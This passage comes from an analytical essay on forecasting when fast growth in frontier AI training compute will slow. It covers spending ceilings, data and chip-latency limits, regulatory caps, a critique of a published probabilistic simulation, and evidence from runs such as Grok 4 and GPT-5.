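A reader in the comments estimated growth from the supply side. Training compute is the product of computing power per square millimetre of silicon, the amount of silicon produced, the share of it used in one run, and the length of the run. The reader expected the first three to grow by about 1.35x, 1.65x and 1.5x a year, or roughly 3.4x combined. The share must eventually stop growing, which would leave 2.2x. Silicon production for AI can grow quickly only while TSMC can switch capacity from other products. Once growth depends on new factories, which another commenter expected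 around 2028, the reader's estimate falls to 1.3x for silicon production and 1.2x for chip performance, or about 1.55x a year combined.

Nesov reached the same figure by adding slow growth in spending to his own estimate, and moved his date for the second 2,000-fold increase to about 2045. Growth of 1.55x a year means doubling every 19 months, almost exactly the Moore's-law rate. Growth could be even slower. Another commenter pointed out that if spending on chips levelled off, chip makers would have less to invest in improving them.

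Either figure would be a clear reversion, but the cause would largely be money. Nesov's $140 billion and $770 billion are prices for whole systems, and a 100-day run uses up only about a fifteenth of a system's value. A run would therefore cost roughly $9 billion to $51 billion, a range that includes Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a company. Cheaper chips would not help for long. Nesov estimates that eliminating suppliers' profits might cut the cost of a system by 60% at most, equivalent to less than three years of growth at the slower rate.

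The commercial condition looks easier to meet than it did in 2025. A reply under the post suggested that AI not much better than that year's models might earn its leading companies around $100 billion a year. According to You and Bye's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that level in August 2026. This makes a halt at a $140 billion system in 2028 less likely, though it does not guarantee a $770 billion system in 2030.

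### Running out of data

Language models learn from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. If a developer uses r tokens per parameter, D tokens can support about 6D²/r operations. For a fixed r, data therefore needs to grow only with the square root of compute. When training compute grows 5x a year, the number of tokens needed grows about 2.2x a year.

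The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, according to Epoch AI, while the largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute, 500 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run would reach that size in the second half of 2028.

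Nesov thinks the text will run out sooner because many newer models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. These models take less compute to train to a given quality but need more data. He estimates that a model using 1/32 of its parameters at a time might need 240 tokens for each parameter in use. At that ratio, 500 trillion tokens would support only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which training compute would reach in early 2027 if the trend continued. But developers can repeat text, and an experiment he cites found that text repeated about five times works nearly as well as fresh text. That raises the limit 25-fold, to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and moves the date to early 2029. This later estimate is probably too optimistic, since much of the web is too poor in quality to use.

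A lack of text would make extra compute less useful, so developers would have less reason to pay for it, though nothing would physically prevent them from using it. Whether that causes a reversion depends on what they can use instead of text. Epoch AI estimated that images and video together could add the equivalent of roughly 400 trillion tokens. Developers can also have existing models generate data. This works best where they can check the results automatically, as in mathematics and programming, but models risk getting worse by learning from their own mistakes.

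Generating data may even increase the compute that goes into a model. In one example Epoch AI worked out, producing synthetic data for a new model takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total doubles. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training the network. Forecasters have to decide whether to count this compute, because leaving it out could make training compute appear to stall while developers were using more than ever.

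Nesov doubted that extra training in reasoning would scale. He pointed to an experiment in which models with this training did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had between 8 and 400 tries at a problem. This suggested that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. He expected the question to be largely settled by 2028. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI's gains increasingly came from work done after initial training, but that more compute in initial training still produced better models. They considered it plausible that data or energy bottlenecks would slow progress by 2030, but also that progress would continue or speed up.

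### Delays between chips

Adding chips to a training run eventually stops helping because the chips have to exchange results. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated where this happens. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* summarises their findings for runs of up to three months. Beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, chips do much less useful work because they spend so much time moving data. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a run is impossible with current methods, however many chips a developer buys.

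The second limit, which they call the latency wall, exists because training is partly sequential. A developer divides the data into batches and updates the model after each batch, and the next batch has to wait for that update. Within each batch, the data passes through the model's layers one after another, and the chips have to communicate at every layer. A model with N parameters trained on 20N tokens in batches of B tokens needs 20N/B updates. Each update takes at least 4 × n × t seconds, where n is the number of layers and t is the delay for one exchange. If the run can last T seconds, the largest possible model has

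N = T × B / (80 × n × t)

parameters. With three months, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, that comes to about 400 trillion parameters, or 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Because compute grows with the square of N, a nine-month run would raise the wall ninefold, if nothing else changed.

Faster chips don't solve the problem unless their connections also improve. Nvidia's H100 does arithmetic faster than its predecessor, the A100, but the largest run it can handle efficiently is smaller. Latency has also improved more slowly than any other important measure of chip performance since 2017. Larger batches are a more promising solution because they reduce the number of updates. They bring little benefit beyond a certain threshold, but that threshold seems to rise with the size of the model or its training data. If it rises as fast as a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues found,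 efficiency starts to fall only at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

If the largest training run grows 5x a year from Grok 4, it would pass 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027, 3 × 10³⁰ at the end of 2030 and 2 × 10³¹ in early 2032. The falling efficiency effectively raises the price of computation, so developers would reach the spending ceiling sooner. It could cause a reversion by itself only if chips lost more than half their efficiency every year. The latency wall would stop growth completely, but few developers could afford to reach it by 2032.

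### Pauses and agreements

People could also stop the trend on purpose. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons growth might leave its current path before 2030, along with shortages of chips or energy and a shift in investor sentiment. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for a few weeks over safety problems, and some people in the industry called for pacing development.

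Pauses of that length hardly affect the growth rate. At 5x a year, training compute grows 125-fold in three years. If every frontier developer stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the old pace, compute would still grow 104-fold, more than ten times the growth at the dividing line. The pause would have to last about 19 of the 36 months to bring the average down to that line. A pause at one company has even less effect, because its rivals can keep training and builders can keep adding chips for that company to use afterwards.

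A binding agreement could cause a reversion much more quickly than any of the physical limits. If governments fixed a maximum size for training runs and enforced it, growth at the frontier would stop once the largest runs reached that size. On the current trend, a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would take effect around mid-2027. If governments instead let the cap double each year, training compute would grow just slowly enough to count as a reversion. A compulsory six-month safety review before every run would delay each model by six months but leave the growth rate unchanged, for the same reason that a constant lead time does.

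How long the reversion lasted would depend on what else the agreement covered. If it limited only training runs, companies could keep buying chips to serve customers. World capacity growing 2.5x a year would increase about 16-fold during a three-year cap, and developers could use it to make up much of the lost growth soon after the cap ended. If the agreement also restricted chip production, developers would not have that added capacity.

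Deliberate limits do not follow from costs or supplies, so the spending formula cannot predict when they would bind. In their scenarios, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla vary chip prices, specialised hardware and spending, but do not weight deliberate limits separately.

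## From three scenarios to a probability distribution

Costs, chips and supply limits give a range of possible reversion dates, but a forecaster also needs to know how likely each date is. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla tried to estimate these probabilities in their 2022 projection. They turned each of their three scenarios into a probability distribution over reversion dates and combined the three in a weighted mixture. They then drew dates from the mixture to simulate training compute up to 2080.

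### One spending ceiling behind all three scenarios

The three authors' post doesn't give the cost of the largest run or the ceiling they assumed, but the spending formula makes it possible to recover the gap between the two. Carey's $10 million and $200 billion are 4.3 orders of magnitude apart, and this gap reproduces all three published totals once the years for specialised hardware are added:

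| Scenario | Years for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | Years to cross a gap of 4.3 orders of magnitude | Years added by specialised hardware | Total | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 | 8.3 | 0 | 8.3 | about 8 |
| Middle | 7 | 9.4 | 3 | 12.4 | about 12 |
| Bullish | 4 | 12.2 | 6 | 18.2 | about 18 |

If each published total is right to within half a year, the ceiling must be 11,000 to 23,000 times the starting cost, a gap of 4.05 to 4.36 orders of magnitude. Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a company is only 2,000 times the starting cost and would give totals of 6.4, 10.2 and 15.4 years. The reconstruction can't determine the two amounts separately, so a $5 million run and a $100 billion ceiling would fit just as well.

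The scenarios therefore differ only in how quickly computation gets cheaper. "Bearish" describes the outlook for chips, and even in that scenario somebody pays about $200 billion for a single training run around 2030. If chips improved at the bearish rate and companies would not spend more than $20 billion on a run, the fast trend would end in 2028. With a $1 billion limit, it would end after 3.9 years, around the end of 2025.

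A ceiling of 1% of GDP was a common assumption at the time. Heim's earlier series, *Transformative AI and Compute*, gives it as the upper end of estimates and describes a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who allowed spending of up to 1% of the largest country's GDP for up to five years. But Cotra and Carey both based their ceilings on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, so their agreement is not independent evidence that anyone would pay this much for AI.

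Cotra also assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years, which is a tenfold fall in cost every 8.3 years. At that rate, with the same gap of 4.3 orders of magnitude, the trend would last 8.9 years. This is much closer to the bearish scenario than to the middle one, because three of the middle scenario's twelve years come from specialised hardware.

### The linear pool

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla gave the bearish scenario a weight of 0.75, the middle one 0.20 and the bullish one 0.05. They then combined the scenarios in a linear pool, which is a weighted average of probability distributions. For any date T,

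P(reversion by T) = 0.75 × P(by T if bearish) + 0.20 × P(by T if middle) + 0.05 × P(by T if bullish)

The mean of a linear pool is the weighted average of its components' means. If the three distributions have means of 8, 12 and 18 years, the pooled mean is 6.0 + 2.4 + 0.9 = 9.3 years, or 2031.

The authors call the weights their best guesses, don't argue for the particular numbers, and invite readers to try others in their online notebook. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the bearish scenario to the middle one delays the mean reversion date by about five months, while moving them to the bullish one delays it by a year. Equal weights would give a mean of 12.7 years, or late 2034.

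The post charts the three distributions and their mixture but gives no formula or width. For illustration, the simplest assumption is a normal distribution (a bell curve) for each scenario, centred on 8, 12 or 18 years, with a standard deviation of two years. The mixture then has one main peak near 2030, a bulge on its right side around 2034 and a thin, almost flat stretch towards 2040. Its median is 8.8 years, half a year below the mean, because the few very late dates raise the mean. An 80% interval runs from 5.8 to 13.4 years, or roughly from late 2027 to mid-2035.

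The bullish scenario has only 5% of the weight, but it accounts for 58% of the variance between scenarios. Forecasters can almost ignore it if they want only a central date, but not if they want to know how much compute there might be in the most extreme cases.

### Why not a logarithmic pool

The main alternative to the linear pool is the logarithmic pool, which raises each distribution to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which one expert puts the chance of an event at 0.1% and another at 50%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives about 3%, whereas the linear pool gives 25%. An expert who is nearly certain that something won't happen has a much larger effect on a logarithmic pool than on a linear one.

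For the three bell curves, the logarithmic pool is another bell curve. Its mean is also 9.3 years and its standard deviation is still two years, as if the scenarios hardly disagreed:

| Reversion before the start of | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 12% | 5% |
| 2030 | 38% | 26% |
| 2032 | 66% | 64% |
| 2035 | 88% | 97% |
| 2037 | 94% | 99.8% |
| 2040 | 97.5% | over 99.99% |

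The two pools give almost the same probability for 2032 but very different ones at the extremes. The linear pool gives a 6% chance that the trend lasts into 2037, while the logarithmic pool gives about 0.2%. This difference depends on the assumed standard deviations. If they were three years instead of two, the chances would be 8% and 3%.

*LLM-Prior* (2025) recommends the logarithmic pool partly because it is "externally Bayesian", which means that if several experts update on the same new evidence, pooling their distributions before or after the update gives the same result. The logarithmic pool also preserves log-concavity, which guarantees a single peak. Bell curves are log-concave, so a logarithmic pool of them has one peak, while a linear pool can have several.

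The linear pool has a different advantage, which is that the pooled probabilities for 2030 and 2031 add up to the pooled probability for the two years together. With a logarithmic pool, this sum generally differs from the result of adding first and then pooling. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can have both this property and external Bayesianity. It also mentions the objection that neither property matters much, because a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief.

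The linear pool is the better choice for these scenarios because at most one of them can be right. The cost of computation can't fall tenfold both every 12 years and every 4 years over the same period. If the weights are the probabilities of the scenarios, the rules of probability require a weighted average, which is what the linear pool is. A 5% chance of the bullish scenario should leave close to a 5% chance of the dates it predicts. A logarithmic pool would nearly eliminate those dates because they are impossible under the bearish scenario, even though that scenario's predictions are irrelevant if it is wrong.

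The failure of external Bayesianity does little harm here as long as the weights change with the evidence. If new price data are twice as likely under the middle scenario as under either of the others, the weights become 0.625, 0.333 and 0.042, and the mean rises from 9.3 to 9.75 years.

A linear pool is also wider than its typical component. In the illustration, the standard deviation rises from 2 to 3.2 years. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) finds that linear pooling tends to have this effect, which helps explain why it does well in practice, because the distributions people combine are often too narrow.

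But pooling can't make up for a missing scenario. The three weights add up to one, so the mixture leaves no separate probability for a loss of investor interest or a government cap. Suppose we added a scenario in which spending stops at $1 billion, with the same two-year spread, and gave it a 10% weight taken proportionally from the other three. The mean would move by only half a year, to 8.8 years, but the chance of a reversion before 2028 would rise from 12% to 19%.

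### How the simulation works

A reversion date alone does not determine how much compute the largest model will use. For that, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla simulated 10,000 paths. According to their description, each path takes five steps:

1. Draw a random sample, with replacement, from the models released since 2010, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope is the fast growth rate.
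2. Do the same with the earlier models, then take the geometric mean of the result and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling. This is the slow growth rate.
3. Draw a reversion date from the pool.
4. Calculate the growth rate in each year as a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates, with a weight that depends on the reversion date.
5. Project compute forward from its level in 2022.

Because the sampling is done with replacement, some models appear several times in a sample and others not at all, so the fitted slope varies between paths. This variation shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on which models are in the data.

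The authors adjusted the slow rate in the second step because they thought the data gave too wide a range for something as well established as Moore's law. They acknowledge that this artificially increases the precision. Sevilla and colleagues measured a 95% interval of 17–29 months, and taking the geometric mean with 20 months narrows it to about 18–24. The narrower interval uses no new data about training compute and depends on the assumption that training compute after a reversion will follow the familiar version of Moore's law.

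The weight in the fourth step starts at 1 in 2022 and falls smoothly. For a reversion date R, the printed formula is equivalent to

w = e^(−x²/2), where x = (t − 2022) / (R − 2022)

If the two doubling times are exactly 6 and 20 months, the doubling time at any moment is 6^w × 20^(1 − w) months. With a reversion date of 2030, growth changes as follows:

| Year | Weight on the fast rate | Doubling time (months) |
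|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 2024 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| 2026 | 0.88 | 6.9 |
| 2028 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| 2030 | 0.61 | 9.6 |
| 2032 | 0.46 | 11.5 |
| 2034 | 0.32 | 13.5 |
| 2038 | 0.14 | 17.0 |

The authors published these projections for the largest model:

| Year | Median (FLOP) | Interval (FLOP) | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.5 |
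| 2030 | 4.7 × 10²⁸ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10²⁹ | about 580 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10³² | 1.9 × 10²⁹ to 5.1 × 10³⁴ | about 280,000 |
| 2050 | 1.8 × 10³⁵ | 6.0 × 10³¹ to 7.2 × 10³⁸ | about 12 million |

In 2030 the median is about 90 times the lower end of the interval, while the upper end is about 6 times the median. This asymmetry makes sense, because an early reversion removes several years of fast growth by 2030, while a very late one adds little to a median path that has hardly slowed. It also means that the bracketed interval can't be two standard deviations either side of the median on a logarithmic scale, which is how the shaded area in the chart is described.

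### The weight at the reversion date

The printed weight is still e^(−1/2), or 0.61, at the reversion date instead of one half. The scenarios labelled 2030, 2034 and 2040 therefore cross the 11-month line later, in 2031.4, 2036.1 and 2043.2, and the pool's mean moves from 2031 to about the start of 2033.

Replacing e^(−x²/2) with 2^(−x²) would make the weight exactly one half at the reversion date. It would also reduce projected compute in later years. With a 2031 reversion date and growth added up year by year, compute in 2050 would be about a quarter of what the printed weight gives.

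The printed weight may match the scenarios better. In the scenarios, compute keeps doubling every six months until the money runs out, but the simulation starts to slow growth immediately. With a 2030 reversion date, compute doubles 13.6 times between 2022 and 2030 rather than 16, which leaves it at about a fifth of what the scenario implies. The printed weight later makes up for this by keeping growth above the slow rate for years after 2030. In the long run, compute is higher by a factor of about 1.4 than if the doubling time had switched abruptly from six months to twenty in 2030. With the corrected weight, it would be lower by a factor of about 2.4.

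The mismatch arises because "reversion date" has two meanings. In the scenarios it is when the cost of a run reaches the ceiling, but in the simulation it is supposed to be the midpoint of a gradual slowdown. A forecaster who changes the weight function should also change the dates that go into it.

### The printed path formula

The fifth step has a more serious problem. The post gives compute t years after 2022 as C(2022) × e^(g*t), where g* is the blended growth rate. This formula assumes a constant growth rate, but g* falls over time, so the formula applies the current, slower rate to all the earlier years. The correct method is to add up the growth from each period.

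For a 2030 reversion date, the printed formula gives about ten doublings by 2030 instead of the 13.6 found by adding up growth, which makes compute 12 times too low. The formula also makes growth nearly stop around 2033, which nothing in the scenarios would cause. Compute would then take more than nine years to double, because the downward revision of past growth would almost cancel each year's new growth.

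The published projections show no such halt, so the code that produced them probably didn't use the formula in this form. The next table compares the doubling times implied by the published medians with those from the printed formulas. It uses fixed doubling times of 6 and 20 months. With fixed rates, a later reversion date always gives more compute, so the median path is the one with the median reversion date, about 2031 in the illustration above.

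| Period | Published median (months) | Growth added up, 2031 reversion | Growth added up, 2040 reversion | Path formula as printed, 2031 reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2030 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 11.6 |
| 2030–2040 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 63 |
| 2040–2050 | 12.7 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 28 |
| 2050–2060 | 12.7 | 19.9 | 15.8 | 20.5 |
| 2060–2070 | 13.4 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 |

Adding up growth fits the published medians much better than the printed formula does, but it doesn't explain them either. The published median still doubles about every 13 months in the 2050s, when almost every path should have slowed to a doubling time of nearly 20 months. Even a reversion in 2040, the central date of the bullish scenario, gives a doubling time of about 16 months in that decade.

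Very late reversion dates in the pool are unlikely to explain the fast growth, because the lower end of the published interval also grows too fast. The lower end should consist mostly of paths with early reversions, which should be growing at close to the slow rate by 2040. Yet it doubles every 14 to 15 months in each decade from 2030 to 2070.

The code may therefore have used a faster slow rate than the text describes, or a weight on the fast rate that falls less far. The method in the second step would give a slow rate of 14 months only if the doubling time before 2010 were 9.8 months. That is less than half the measured 21.3 months, and ordinary sampling variation can't explain so large a gap. The weight on the fast rate could instead have levelled off near 0.3 rather than approaching zero. Checking the authors' code is the only way to tell which of these happened, or whether the cause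 was something else.

The discrepancy grows over time. Adding up growth from the published 2025 median, with reversion in 2031, gives 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, about half the published figure, and 1.4 × 10³³ FLOP in 2050, about 130 times less than the published figure. On this recalculated path, compute would reach the published 2050 level around 2062. The published projections for 2040 and later therefore do not reliably follow from the stated assumptions.

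### Assumptions that better code would not fix

The scenarios involve different rates of chip progress, but the simulation uses the same slow rate after every reversion. At a fixed spending ceiling, where growth comes only from cheaper computation, each scenario implies its own later rate:

| Scenario | Doubling time at a fixed ceiling (months) | Yearly change in spending needed for a 20-month doubling |
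|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 43 | +25% |
| Middle | 25 | +9% |
| Bullish | 14 | −15% |

In the bearish scenario, a developer who reached the $200 billion spending ceiling in 2030 and then doubled compute every twenty months would be spending about $18 trillion on one run in 2050. With 3% annual economic growth, the ceiling would have risen only to about $360 billion. A developer who kept spending $200 billion would have about 88 times less compute in 2050. Three quarters of the pool's weight is on this scenario, so the simulated compute for 2050 would be too high for most paths even if the code followed the printed formulas exactly.

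In the bullish scenario, by contrast, the simulated growth after reversion is too slow, because compute could keep growing faster than the Moore's-law rate at constant spending. Paths that revert late should therefore also grow faster afterwards than paths that revert early. The simulation gives all paths the same slow rate, apart from random variation, so it leaves out a large source of long-run uncertainty.

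The simulation also draws the fast growth rate and the reversion date separately, although under the spending argument faster growth brings an earlier reversion. In the bearish scenario, the cost of a run reaches the ceiling in 6.7 years if compute doubles every five months, and in 9.9 years if it doubles every seven. Compute at the ceiling differs by a factor of less than two between these cases, because the amount spent and the price of computation determine it. But separate draws can pair both growth rates with the same reversion date. If that date is 8.3 years away, the five-month trend produces about 50 times as much compute as the seven-month trend. Separate draws therefore overstate the uncertainty about compute around the time of the reversion.

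The projection also depends on which models are used to fit the growth rate. Resampling shows how much the slope varies within one set of models, but it doesn't test whether that set is the right one. The projection is for the largest model, yet its fast rate comes from the whole sample since 2010. Over eight years, compute grows about 830-fold at the large-scale models' 9.9-month doubling time and about 65,000-fold at a six-month doubling time. If the slower series better represents the largest models, their compute was already growing at close to the 11-month doubling time when the simulation began. None of the 10,000 simulated paths includes this possibility.

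## Has the reversion begun?

Training compute was still on the fast trend in September 2025. It is hard to tell whether it has stayed there, because leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI warns that its data on closed frontier models, which people can use but not download, is limited after early 2025.

The headline rate of 5x a year is therefore weak evidence about the past year. Epoch AI updated the page in November 2026, but it also describes the trend as a roughly ten-thousandfold increase since 2020. At 5x a year, that increase takes 5.7 years, so a line that starts in early 2020 ends around the autumn of 2025.

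### The largest known runs

For fourteen months after December 2023, no known training run used more compute than Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Then, within five months, xAI and OpenAI released three models that had used at least four times as much:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
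| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 10 |

The ten largest models at each date are a better guide than individual record-setting models. The geometric mean of their training compute, calculated from Epoch AI's table of models, rose from 9.1 × 10²³ FLOP in September 2022 to 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in September 2025, when the table ends. That is an 81-fold increase. The fast trend would have given a 64-fold increase over the same period, and the dividing line between fast growth and a reversion is about tenfold.

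Growth was slower towards the end of that period. From December 2023 to September 2025 the mean rose 3.6x a year, and much of the increase came from Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. The other seven models in the top ten used between 3.0 and 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at most slightly more than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Without the three big runs, the ten largest would have grown only 2.3x a year, a borderline rate. The evidence for fast growth up to September 2025 is good, but for the last two years it depends heavily on two companies, xAI and OpenAI.

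### Why GPT-5 was smaller

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in summer 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier GPT model had taken more than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) explains that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text. It includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to problems.

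*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, gives two reasons for this choice. One was a shortage of chips. GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI had kept to its usual pattern of making each generation about a hundred times larger. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. The run would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. OpenAI also lacked a single site large enough to do the run efficiently.

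The other reason was that, for a time, teaching a model to reason in post-training gave similar improvements to more pretraining at a tiny fraction of the cost. GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people, and in You's view OpenAI itself considered it worse at programming than one of Anthropic's smaller models. OpenAI could have waited another year to build something much larger, but it was under pressure to release a better model sooner.

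Both reasons were likely to weaken. Post-training cannot continue to use little compute if developers keep scaling it up, and Epoch AI's researchers thought its growth could not continue at that pace for much more than a year. The chip shortage also eased. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 290,000 H100 equivalents for 100 days if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. That is only about a sixth of the computing power Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had by the end of 2025.

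Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but it is unclear whether it did. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in September 2026, but a higher score does not imply a larger training run. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, was a better model and used less compute.

### The silence after Grok 4

In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its research still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The summary may have been out of date, since it also listed Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest data centre, at about 700,000 H100 equivalents, a figure Meta's Prometheus had passed in May.

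Long gaps between records are common even when growth is fast. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 3 in 2025, developers took 9 to 18 months each time to at least double the record for training compute. Grok 3 was the last run known to do so, since Grok 4 used only 1.4 times as much compute. By September 2026, 19 months later, no known run had used twice as much compute as Grok 3. That is slightly longer than any earlier gap, but developers were also disclosing less.

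There are rumours of larger runs. R&D World, a trade publication, reported that xAI planned to train Grok 5 on its Colossus 2 cluster, had delayed it beyond the end of 2025, and would give it 6 trillion parameters, twice the rumoured figure for Grok 4. Even if this is accurate, calculating the training compute would require knowing how much data xAI used and how many parameters the model uses for each token, since the rumoured design uses only some of them.

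The next table extends Grok 4's compute at different rates, first to December 2026 and then to July 2028, three years after its release.

| Growth after Grok 4 | Largest run by December 2026 (FLOP) | Largest run by July 2028 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁸ |
| Doubling every 6 months | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Doubling every 11 months (dividing line) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.9 × 10²⁷ |
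| Doubling every 20 months (Moore's-law rate) | 9.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |

If Grok 4 is still the largest run, growth since July 2025 has been below even the Moore's-law rate. This would not yet be a reversion, because a 17-month lull can easily end. A single run of 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP before July 2028 would keep the record at or above the dividing line. Colossus 2 alone could complete such a run in about 100 days at its current size of 1.5 million H100 equivalents, again assuming 40% of rated speed.

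In late 2025, You expected a lull of about this length. He estimated that nobody would do a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. If he was right, and if pretraining accounted for nearly all the compute, the record would take at least 18 months after Grok 4 to double. But post-training now uses much more compute than it did. A model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and the same amount of post-training would be above the dividing line in December 2026 without contradicting his forecast.

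### How precise an estimate would have to be

Even if Epoch AI had an estimate for every model, it might not be able to distinguish these growth rates yet. It labels its estimates "Confident" (accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction), "Likely" (within a factor of 10), or "Speculative" (within a factor of 30). The December 2026 figure for a six-month doubling is only 2.4 times the figure at the dividing line, so both could fall within the uncertainty of a single "Confident" estimate.

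The gap widens to a factor of 3 about 21 months after Grok 4, in the spring of 2027, and to a factor of 10 only after 44 months, in early 2029. These dates are optimistic because they treat the estimate for Grok 4 as exact. Transformer reports that some people thought Grok 4 might have used 10²⁷ FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10²⁶. Every figure in the table would rise or fall in proportion to the Grok 4 estimate.

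Averaging ten models reduces the error only if the individual errors are largely independent, and for closed models they may not be. Epoch AI sometimes estimates these models' compute from leaks, partial information about hardware, or benchmark scores. When it searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it looked for ones that scored at least as well as models already known to be that large. Scores are a reasonable way to find candidates, but using them to estimate compute could hide a slowdown. If developers learned to get better results from the same compute, estimates based on scores would overstate how much compute newer models used.

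Counting large models might also help. Epoch AI calculated that, if existing trends continued, there would be around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The table up to September 2025 contains three. A shortfall would suggest slower growth, unless the missing models exist and nobody has been able to estimate their compute.

### Compute outside the final run

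A company can expand its compute rapidly without training larger models, because it can use the additional chips to run experiments or serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. R&D had a larger share in 2024, and Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments.

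OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to the reports used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If about $5 billion of that went to research in 2024 and half the total did in 2025, research spending rose by about 60% while total cloud spending rose by 140%. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI went from GPT-4.5 to a flagship model that took less compute to train.

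This makes a reversion possible even during a boom. Suppose a company's compute grows 4x a year but the share it uses for its largest training run halves each year. That run then grows only 2x a year, just below the dividing line.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A model's training compute includes the reinforcement learning used to produce the final model, but not the trials developers run beforehand, and outsiders usually can't tell the two apart. An estimate based only on the model's size and the amount of pretraining text would miss nearly all of the reinforcement learning, and could show a reversion that hadn't happened.

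Epoch AI's figures for the share of research compute that goes to final runs are not an independent check, because Epoch AI calculates them from its own estimates of training compute. It converts those estimates into dollars and compares them with what the company spent up to a quarter before the models came out. If Epoch AI doesn't know about a large run, the calculated share will be too low.

### Chips, sites and laboratories

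Data on hardware is more recent and more complete than data on training runs. Each series below would imply a different run in December 2026 if the largest run had grown in proportion to it since Grok 4:

| Series | Growth per year | Implied largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5x | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3x | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4x | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

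All three results exceed the 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the dividing line, so the hardware for continued fast growth seems to exist. These series cannot show whether anyone used it for a single training run.

Worldwide, growth in the computing power of newly sold chips slowed sharply, from about 6x in 2023, when developers and cloud companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100, to about 2.5x a year since 2024. The training compute of the ten largest models still grew 3.6x a year from December 2023 to September 2025, so training compute can outpace chip sales for a while. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

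A further slowdown would take time to affect the largest runs, because frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Raw operations are also an imperfect measure of what chips can do. In one year the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x, while computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6x.

The size of the largest data centre is more relevant, since most frontier training happens at one site. But its growth rate of 3.3x a year is based on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI simulated errors in their sizes and dates, it got rates from 2.3x, which is still slightly above the dividing line, to 5.1x.

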